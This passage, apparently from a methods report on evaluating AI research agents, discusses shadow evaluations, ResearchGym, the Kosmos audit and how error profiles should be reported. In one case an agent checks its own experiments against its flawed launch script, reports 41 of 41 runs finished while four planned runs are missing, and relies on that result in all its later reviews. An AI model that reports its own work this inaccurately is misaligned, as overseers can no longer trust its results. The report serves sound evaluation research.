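The backtracking figure combines failures that are separate in the shadow evaluations. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new description of atoms for a model of the forces between them. Its method beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged that the method also missed its target for data efficiency and performed worse on all three new materials, and then wrote the paper. This could count as staying with a dead end, because the agent never replaced the method, or as giving up too early, because it had no time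 limit.

The audit also has no comparison group because none of the 135 papers was valid, so Lee and colleagues could not check whether successful runs contain less of this behavior. Careful human researchers also narrow their plans and report shortfalls, but under the scientists' strict conditions every such decision counted as a failure.

Parts of the paper still describe an earlier version with 105 submissions. Lee and colleagues write that they drew the 64 trajectories from 105 submissions, but also that the trajectories cover all nine agents, which together wrote 135 submissions. If the pool was 105, the sample may underrepresent the agents added later.

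### Early mistakes that nobody catches

A small error that the agent never notices can also send a run off course. In another trajectory from the audit, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, and took the list of expected experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 experiments had finished, although four planned ones were missing, and the agent relied on this result in all its later reviews.

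*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. The agent made a small error and carried on. An agent that wrongly clears a molecule at this stage could do every later step correctly and still recommend a harmful drug.

In both cases, rereading the later steps would not reveal the problem, because each one follows correctly from what came before. Fable 5's error would have been visible if the agent had compared its results with the original plan.

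Agents also misjudge whether their own experiments are still running. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from 2025 papers that leading conferences had singled out. The agent receives a paper's data, scoring program and baseline methods, but not the paper's own method, and tries to beat the baselines. In one run, an agent sent more than 55 messages to monitor a stalled training job while the log repeated the same line. In another, the agent launched three jobs at once, found their logs empty and canceled all three after 52 minutes. These are small-scale examples of following a dead end and dropping an idea too soon.

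### Whether the idea or the execution fails

In the main experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent with GPT-5 three times on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model credit per run. The agent beat the best baseline in 1 of 15 runs. That run also beat the human authors on one of the task's two main measures, but no run beat the baseline on the other. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of each task's parts.

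Here too, the agents usually chose one approach at the start and varied its details, even though the instructions left the method open and encouraged them to search the literature. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on continual learning and found that every agent had combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing important weights. The methods had different names but were nearly interchangeable.

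To find out whether better ideas would help, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran the agent once more on each task with a short description of the original paper's idea. None of these runs beat the baseline, and the team concluded that execution is a bigger obstacle than ideas. In one run, the agent tried to generate artificial training data, as the idea required, but its generator never produced any. It scored 71, compared with the original paper's 4,101.

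The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On a task about splitting materials science text into units that a model can process, the run with the hint reached 83% of the authors' score, while the best run without it reached 49%. The hint clearly helped on this task, but not enough to beat the authors' score.

Kirgis and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents can do the engineering but lack judgment. The two studies are easier to reconcile given their different models and budgets. GPT-5 is much older than Opus 4.8, and $10 buys far less trial and error than $3,000. An agent that cannot get its code to run fails before poor judgment can matter. As agents get better at execution, a larger share of their remaining failures should come from poor choices about what to do.

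### Whether longer runs find more

Mitchener and colleagues report that the number of valuable findings from Kosmos rose with the number of cycles, whereas longer runs should eventually stop helping if agents go off course over time. The other studies found little or no benefit from extra time, but they measured different things.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
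| Kosmos | Cycles completed (5, 10 or 20) | Findings that collaborating scientists called valuable | Rose steadily |
| Into the Unknown | Time that one agent spent on different papers | Share of conditions the paper met | No link |
| ResearchGym | Hours elapsed, plus 12 extra hours for the best runs | Best score on a fixed measure | Leveled off after about nine hours |
| Shadow evaluations | One extra day | The agents' own reviews | Still below acceptance |

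The scientists who had supplied the data for Kosmos read the report and said how many findings they considered "valuable or significant". They were not asked how many findings were worthless, or to verify the ones they counted. If a short run reports four findings, three of them valuable, and a long run reports 16, six of them valuable, the number of valuable findings doubles while their share falls from 75% to 38%. A scientist who has to separate the good findings from the rest might prefer the short run.

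The same scientists estimated how long the work would have taken them. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months for a 20-cycle run, about twice the figure for five cycles, so the estimated work per cycle fell by about half. Because the comparison included only seven scientists and no run of more than 20 cycles, it is weak evidence about much longer runs.

In Rodriques and Hinks's experience, longer runs are more likely to end up in a rabbit hole, and they expect that the value of a run might eventually decline as it gets longer. An Alzheimer's disease study in the Kosmos paper fits this. Mitchener and colleagues ran Kosmos for 35 cycles, generated reports after cycles 8 and 35, and found the earlier one more cohesive. They brought the run back on course by writing new titles and summaries based on the earlier report, then having Kosmos produce a final report from these and the full set of analyses.

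Lee and colleagues tested the link with run time using Somers' D, which compares runs in pairs:

D = (pairs in which the longer run scored higher − pairs in which it scored lower) ÷ all pairs with different run times

D is 1 if the longer run always scored higher and −1 if it always scored lower. When the same agent worked on different papers, D was −0.02 for the integrity conditions and −0.06 for the scientists' other conditions. Without ties, a D of −0.06 means the longer run scored higher in 47% of pairs and lower in 53%. The 95% interval for −0.06 runs from −0.26 to 0.14, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

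When different agents worked on the same paper, D was about −0.3. Longer runs did worse in that comparison because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and met about half of the scientists' other conditions, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran for a median of 2.9 hours and met about three quarters. These D values come from the paper's table of results, and the text beside it gives slightly different ones. The text also lists Sol as the only agent with papers that passed the integrity check, which was no longer true once the comparison included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

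Even comparing runs of the same agent cannot show what extra time does. Harder research directions probably take longer and also lead to lower scores, which could hide a real benefit. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran a better test by extending the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. The results did not improve, and the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

All four results can be true together. A system that searches widely, such as Kosmos, keeps adding findings, so the number of good ones can rise even if the search becomes less efficient. An agent that must produce one paper or one method benefits from a longer run only if it uses the extra time to replace a bad plan.

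### Checks on the shadow evaluations

The harness could have caused the failures in the shadow evaluations. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased part of the agent's memory. This may have contributed to the agents forgetting their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the best review tool available to it. However, the Personas run had the same kinds of failure despite having fewer resets.

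Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started to write. It found a clearly better dataset, with a real change over time or place instead of an artificial one. But its experiments were still too small, and it also ended with a negative result.

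The grading has weaknesses too. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the evaluation. Several of its leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they say this could have influenced how they designed the evaluation and interpreted the results. They have published the reviews so that others can judge.

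No human researcher attempted either question in six days. The original authors had months and used far more computing power, so the scores show that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not how a person would have done under the same limits. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

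### Keeping a record of hypotheses

Most of the remedies in these studies failed. The ban on early writing did not make the Personas agent explore for longer, and the automated reviews did not make either agent start again. Turning on the model's extended reasoning improved the literature review and the writing, but the same kinds of failure remained. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after the pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much like what the research agents had done with their own data.

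Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried a more structured harness, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which keeps a permanent record of every hypothesis and the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and as refuted once the probability falls to 0.2. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test any further, with a written reason.

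These thresholds could protect good ideas from weak tests. Under the formula for failed tests, an idea that starts at 50% falls below 20% after one failed test with a power of 0.8, or after five independent failed tests with a power of 0.3. But the protocol does not do this calculation. The agent states each new probability itself, so it can still overreact to a weak result.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structure a simulation of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. They ran GPT-5.5 three times with the protocol and three times in an ordinary planning harness. In the planning harness, the agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of the moves that followed a piece of evidence updated a belief.

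That difference is partly built into the comparison, because the protocol includes a tool for updating beliefs and using it counts as an update. The cases in which an agent revised its assessment are more informative. In a study of double perovskites, a family of crystals in which two different metals share one kind of position in the structure, one agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance and lowered this to 14% after testing. It then refined the explanation, raised the chance to 58%, and rejected that version too. Both rejections remain in the record, so a later reader can see why the agent dropped each version.

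The protocol did less to challenge ideas the agent already favored. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. As Takahara and Mizoguchi note, the agent may have been right about all of them, or it may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, already past the threshold for support.

The comparison measured how the agents worked, not whether their conclusions were more often correct. The agent with the protocol confirmed its final rules on compounds it had not yet examined, but Takahara and Mizoguchi do not report results from the same test for the planning agent's conclusions. The protocol also depends on a capable model. GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, but in one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations without attaching a result to any of the three.

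Another option is to run the agent several times from scratch. Edison's researchers often run Kosmos repeatedly on the same objective to sample different lines of research. This helps if the runs differ, but the 20 or more ResearchGym runs that all arrived at the same kind of method suggest that sometimes they won't.

### Evidence from newer models

Newer Claude models carry out a given research direction better than Opus 4.8, the model used in both main shadow evaluations. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 met 80% of the scientists' conditions other than integrity, and Opus 4.8 met 60%. But the scientists had already chosen the direction and listed what a good paper must contain, so these scores do not show whether Opus 5.5 would abandon a nearly finished paper if the evidence contradicted it.

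Repeating the shadow evaluations with newer models would test this directly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their plan does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that met the most conditions in *Into the Unknown*.

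## How an error profile should be reported

A scientist deciding how far to trust a research agent needs an error profile, which breaks the agent's overall accuracy down by kind of task or statement and gives the counts and uncertainty behind each rate. Some of the items a profile needs appear in published proposals, and others follow from the evidence on how agents fail.

### What published guidance recommends

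Two official documents from 2026 concentrate on benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models, the last stage of which covers analyzing and reporting results. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers shared their findings on the reliability of agents. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), available from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions, such as how to design the harness. It refers readers to the NIST draft, to a protocol from the evaluation group METR, and to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026).

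Researchers' proposals are more specific about agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that evaluators identify the exact model and its reasoning budget, describe the harness, including its retries and subagents, and state whether the agent had network access. It also recommends counting attempted, completed and externally verified outcomes separately. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds full logs, including failures, and a reporting plan written before the test. Such a plan makes it harder to pick the most flattering breakdown afterward.

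Practice lags behind these proposals. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate parts of research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. About two thirds disclosed how many attempts they made and how they selected results. This last figure is rough because a second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed with the first on just six of ten sampled systems.

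| Item | What to publish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rates by type | Correct and total statements for data, literature and interpretation | Evidence |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for clustering within reports | Both |
| Severity | Number of errors at each level of seriousness | Proposals, adapted to research |
| Abstentions | Refusals and undecided cases, apart from errors | Evidence |
| Runs | Number attempted and completed, and the rule for choosing which to show | Both |
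| Configuration | Exact model, harness and budget | Both |
| Leakage | Training cutoff, web access and what evaluators blocked | Evidence |
| Graders | Agreement, and error rates against human labels | Both |
| Human baseline | Scientists' error rate under the same rubric | Evidence |
| Dead ends | Effort behind no final claim, and time taken to change course | Evidence |

### Rates by type of statement

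The accuracy of a report depends on its mix of statements. With the rates from the Kosmos audit, it is:

accuracy = 0.855 × share of data statements + 0.821 × share of literature statements + 0.579 × share of interpretations

The published accuracy of 79.4% reflects a sample in which 19% of the statements were interpretations. A report in which half the statements were interpretations would be about 71% accurate, and one made entirely of interpretations would be 58% accurate. The 71% is less certain than the published figure because half of it depends on an accuracy rate measured on only 19 statements. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 59% to 83%, even if all the statements are independent.

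A narrative of 25 claims with the audit's mix would contain about five errors on average (25 × 0.206), whether or not the errors are independent. If they were independent, the chance that all 25 claims are right would be about 0.3%. A reader can also use the breakdown to decide what to check first. About two of the five errors would be among the four or five interpretations, so checking an interpretation is 2.7 times as likely to reveal an error as checking another statement.

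A conclusion that needs one statement of each type would hold 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%, of the time if errors were independent. The evaluators assumed that the context of each interpretation was correct, so 0.579 is already close to the probability that an interpretation is correct given correct context. The main unknown is how often data errors and literature errors coincide. The conclusion would hold 39% of the time if they never do and 48% if they overlap as much as possible. The small sample adds more uncertainty than the unknown overlap, since the interval for interpretations alone would put the result anywhere from 25% to 54%.

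Eulig proposes a related breakdown for individual findings. Evaluators would separately measure whether the result is correct, whether the explanation is correct, and whether the agent acknowledged its limits and revised its beliefs when the evidence required it. Scientists would trust an agent as a coauthor only if it passed a threshold on all three, and would otherwise treat it as a tool.

### Rates by type of task

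OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) includes success rates by type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

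The rates by type of work varied much more. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. A researcher who relied on the 46% figure would check the agents' monitoring too much and their serving code too little. The two rates cover a different period from the 46%, so they are not a breakdown of it.

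A breakdown also helps show whether agents have improved or their assignments have become easier. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work. If 39% of the tasks are monitoring, overall success is 46%. If monitoring grows to 60%, overall success rises to 57%, even though the agents have not improved at either kind. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

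An error profile should list human interventions in a separate column. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI excluded outcomes the classifier was uncertain about. If a classifier is uncertain about 20% of tasks and classifies half of the rest as successful, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, even if all its definite classifications are correct.

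An agent can also complete a requested task without reaching a sound conclusion. A report could include these rates alongside a profile of statement errors, but they cannot replace one.

### Intervals that allow for clustering

Statements from the same report are not independent, so 34 statements from one report carry less information than 34 statements from 34 reports. Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

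design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of statements per report and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on statements from the same report. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent statements that would carry the same information.

The Kosmos audit averaged 34 statements per report. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 4.3, and the 102 statements would be equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The interval around 79.4% would widen from 71–86% to about 60–91%. Sampling three statements from each of 34 reports would require the same number of verdicts but lower the design effect to 1.2, so the sample would be equivalent to 85 independent statements.

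Three reports are too few to estimate ρ well. With more reports, evaluators could use the mixed models that Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. These models estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, such as the report, the scientific field or the evaluator. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by measuring a rate on many random resamples of the data. Evaluators of research reports should resample whole reports, because resampling single statements would ignore the clustering.

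### Severity and abstentions

An error rate counts a misspelled gene name the same as a false discovery. Rabanser and colleagues developed a severity scale for rule violations by agents, such as deleting data without permission. They score each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0), and calculate risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations.

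The same scale could apply to wrong statements, but multiplying the error rate by average severity can hide important differences. Suppose one agent makes 20 errors in 100 statements, 18 of them low severity and two high. Its risk is 0.20 × 0.325, or 0.065. Another agent makes six errors in 100 statements, all of them high severity, for a risk of 0.06. The second agent looks slightly safer even though it makes three times as many serious errors. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since averaging can hide rare catastrophes. A profile should therefore give the number of errors at each severity level.

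A natural way to rate the severity of an error in a research report is to correct it and see how the findings change. Severity is low if every finding still holds, medium if a finding becomes weaker and high if one no longer holds. Evaluators should make the correction instead of guessing its effect, because a fifth of the criticisms that referees called minor in the 936-agent study overturned the headline conclusion.

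An error profile should report abstentions separately because they can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Claude Fable 5 had the highest analysis score in the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, 83.8 against 81.7 for Claude Opus 5, but it completed only 57% of the analysis tasks. When the researchers used Opus's results for the tasks Fable had refused, the combined score was 79.1. This is lower than Opus's own score, so Opus must have done better than Fable on the tasks Fable completed, and Fable's apparent lead came from which tasks it answered.

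Counting every abstention as an error would penalize agents that are right to abstain, such as one that declines to draw a conclusion from only four cell lines. Huang and colleagues separately reported how often each model committed to a hypothesis and how good its hypotheses were.

### Runs, settings and leakage

A profile should cover every run, including those that produced nothing. Wiedmann and colleagues calculated completion rates over all runs, but scores only over the runs that finished. On a task about how RNA molecules fold, finished runs closed 85% of the gap between the language model alone and a specialist model. Only 62% of runs finished, so the average falls to 53% if the others count as no progress. Someone choosing an agent needs both numbers, because allowing more time may let more runs finish.

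Publishing only the best of several runs can distort results even more. If each run has a 30% chance of producing a sound report, and a developer can recognize and publish the best of five, the published report will be sound 83% of the time, but a user who runs the agent once will still have only a 30% chance of getting a sound one.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails predictably. Rabanser and colleagues score each task with (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never completes it and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. They then average the scores over tasks. Two agents could each succeed in half of their runs, one on the same tasks every time and the other at random. Users can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but they would have to check everything the second one does. Rabanser and colleagues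 also measure whether repeated runs take similar steps, but note that such consistency may be less desirable in open-ended creative work.

An error profile should name the exact model and harness because changing either can completely change an agent's results, as GPT-OSS-120B's scores in two harnesses showed. It should also state the budget so that readers can compare value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same overall on Huang and colleagues' benchmark (75.8 and 75.6), but Sol cost $0.38 per task and Opus $1.34.

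Leakage controls should cover training data as well as the web. Huang and colleagues used a sealed environment without network access, which prevents an agent from looking up answers but not from recalling them from its training data. In two of the Kosmos runs that reproduced earlier findings, the findings were unpublished or newer than the language models' training data. In a third, the finding was already in print, and Mitchener and colleagues report only that Kosmos did not access it during the run. The first two runs are therefore stronger evidence that Kosmos worked out the answer. Where an answer is available online, the most useful control is a second score with that answer blocked, as in the tests against Cochrane reviews.

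### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Graders also make mistakes, but evaluators can correct for them if they know how often. Sensitivity is the share of sound statements that a grader accepts, and specificity is the share of unsound statements that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a sample that humans and the judge model have both graded. The corrected rate is:

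corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose Kosmos's evaluators had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. These values are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Type of statement | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 87.3% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 50.5% |
| All | 79.4% | 79.2% |

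The overall rate barely changes, but the rate for interpretation falls by seven points. Imperfect grading multiplies every true difference between rates by *J*, the denominator of the formula, which is 0.75 here. Grading errors would therefore have made the gap between interpretation and the other types look smaller than it is. This assumes that evaluators judge all types equally well, but interpretations are probably harder to judge.

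The correction also makes a rate less certain. If *p* is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, *n* the number of statements graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of sound and unsound statements in the calibration set, the standard error is approximately:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀) ÷ *J*

If 58% of 200 interpretations are accepted, the uncorrected rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Correcting the rate by dividing by *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) raises the margin to 9 points. If sensitivity and specificity were estimated from only 50 sound and 50 unsound statements, the margin rises to 12 points.

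The calibration set must also resemble the material under test. Goo and colleagues measured their strictest citation verifier on human-labeled claims, where it accepted 25% of supported citations and 3% of unsupported ones. With those error rates, it would accept at most 25% of any set of citations, yet it accepted at least 82% of those in agents' answers. The formula would then put the share of supported citations at about 359%, which is impossible. The verifier's error rates are evidently very different on agents' sentences, perhaps because those sentences stay closer to the wording of their sources.

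Comparisons between agents need particular care because a judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than another's. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to apply one calibration to several models without justification. When two agents have similar scores, even a modest bias can rank them in the wrong order. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting how well judges agree with humans and with each other, and how much the results depend on the judge's prompt. Zhang and Li's experiment with reversed data showed that the prompt can have a large effect.

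Statements written by scientists should be graded in the same way as the agent's, to provide a human baseline. If the graders don't know who wrote each statement and judge both groups equally well, their mistakes will shrink the measured difference between scientists and the agent but will not reverse it. The sample would have to be much larger than the Kosmos audit's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 58% accuracy for an agent and 75% for scientists, evaluators would need about 117 independent interpretations from each.

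### Measuring dead ends

Statement errors do not reveal how much of a run was wasted. Evaluators could calculate several measures of dead ends from trajectories, though these are suggestions based on failures in long runs and not established metrics. The simplest is the share of effort that contributed to nothing in the final report:

unused share = compute spent on tasks that no final claim depends on ÷ total compute

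Kosmos cites a notebook or paper for every statement, so the share of its work that goes unused can be roughly estimated. An average run has 166 data analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, and produces three or four reports. If each report presents one discovery that draws on eight or nine tasks, the reports draw on at most 36 of the 202 tasks. At least 82% of the work is then unused, assuming that all tasks use the same resources.

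The unused 82% of Kosmos's effort was not necessarily wasted. An analysis that rules out a rival explanation or reveals a problem with the data is useful even if no report cites it, and a good human laboratory also has many unused results. The measure can also miss dead ends. In the TabPFN shadow evaluation, the agent turned its failed approaches into a paper about why such approaches fail, so most of its effort would count as used. An agent could also lower its unused share by citing every notebook it produced. The measure is most informative when evaluators compare similar runs and read a sample of the unused tasks.

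A second measure is how long an agent takes, in hours or compute, to change course after disconfirming evidence. Deciding when to start the clock is difficult. Carrying on after one failed test is sensible if the test was weak, so starting the clock at the first failure would reward agents that give up too soon. Evaluators could instead start it when the combined evidence brings the probability that the idea is correct below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 20%. But they would have to estimate the power of each test, and people who already know that an idea failed tend to think the evidence was clear earlier than it was.

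Some agents never change course, so their delay has no end point. Leaving them out would make the average delay look better as more agents failed to change course. A profile should report the share of agents that never changed course alongside the median delay for the rest.

An agent can keep its delay short by dropping every idea at the first setback, so evaluators also need a measure of premature abandonment. They could properly test a random sample of abandoned ideas and report how many turn out to be good. This would take a lot of resources, and if the evaluators couldn't make an idea work, that would not prove the agent was right to drop it.

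To account for irrelevant findings, evaluators should also give the share of reported findings that scientists in the field consider worth pursuing. The Kosmos paper gives the number of valuable findings but not the total, so readers cannot calculate the share. Because experts may disagree about a finding's value, evaluators should collect their ratings independently and publish the level of agreement.

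*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends plotting success against trajectory length, which could show where longer runs stop helping. But difficult questions tend to take longer, so the plot needs runs of different lengths on the same question.

### An example profile for Kosmos

The Kosmos paper already supplies part of a profile. The counts and the interval in the table are reconstructions from its published percentages.

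| Item | Available for Kosmos (2025) | Not found in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Rates by type | Data 47 of 55, literature 23 of 28, interpretation 11 of 19 | The counts themselves |
| Uncertainty | 71% to 86% overall if statements are independent | Number of statements and errors in each report |
| Severity | No entry | Number of errors that overturn a finding |
| Abstentions | Evaluators could answer "unsure" before giving a final verdict | Number of unsure answers, and of runs with no finding |
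| Runs | Three reports described as representative | Number of runs attempted, and the selection rule |
| Configuration | Up to 12 hours, with about 202 tasks per run | Exact language models, and cost per run |
| Leakage | Checks for the three runs that reproduced earlier findings | Checks for the 102 audited statements |
| Graders | Experts worked without seeing Kosmos's code or citations | Agreement, sensitivity and specificity |
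| Human baseline | Estimates of how long the work would take a scientist | Scientists' error rate under the same rubric |
| Dead ends | Tasks per run, and a source for every statement | Unused share, delay and share of findings worth pursuing |

Edison Scientific could fill in many of the missing entries with very little effort. It can look up how many runs it attempted and which models it used, and it could calculate the unused share from the citations in its reports. Publishing the counts would add one column to a table.

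Expert time costs more, but an audit needs only a modest amount. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours to complete a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At that pace, checking the 55 data statements would take 110 hours, and checking the 28 literature statements would take seven if each required reading only one paper. Allowing half an hour for each interpretation would add about ten hours, bringing the total to about 127, or less than a month of one expert's time. Having a second expert check a quarter of the statements would add about 32 hours.

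The error rate for interpretations is the least certain, but it is also the easiest to estimate more precisely, because the rubric requires no new data analysis. Scoring about 94 independent interpretations would take about 47 hours and narrow the margin of error to 10 points. The audit averaged six interpretations per report, so this would require about 15 reports, or somewhat more to account for clustering.

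Repeated runs can be the largest expense. Five runs of a shadow evaluation, each with $3,000 of model credit, would cost up to $15,000 per question, excluding graphics processors and reviewers. A human baseline is also expensive if scientists repeat the whole project. Evaluators could avoid most of that cost by asking scientists only to interpret results an agent had already produced. This would still test the skill for which Kosmos had the lowest rate.

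Publishing full traces has other drawbacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* acknowledges that privacy and security will limit what evaluators can archive, and a company may not want competitors to see its harness. Independent auditors could examine the traces confidentially and publish only the error rates.

Whether auditing is worth the expense depends on how people use the conclusions. Suppose a laboratory plans to test ten of an agent's conclusions at $20,000 each, and each conclusion needs one statement of every type. A manager who relies on the 79.4% expects about two to fail. At 41%, about six would fail, and the four unexpected failures would cost $80,000. A month of auditing would probably cost less and would also serve the agent's other users. A student who uses an agent to find background reading would need only the counts by type and the configuration details.
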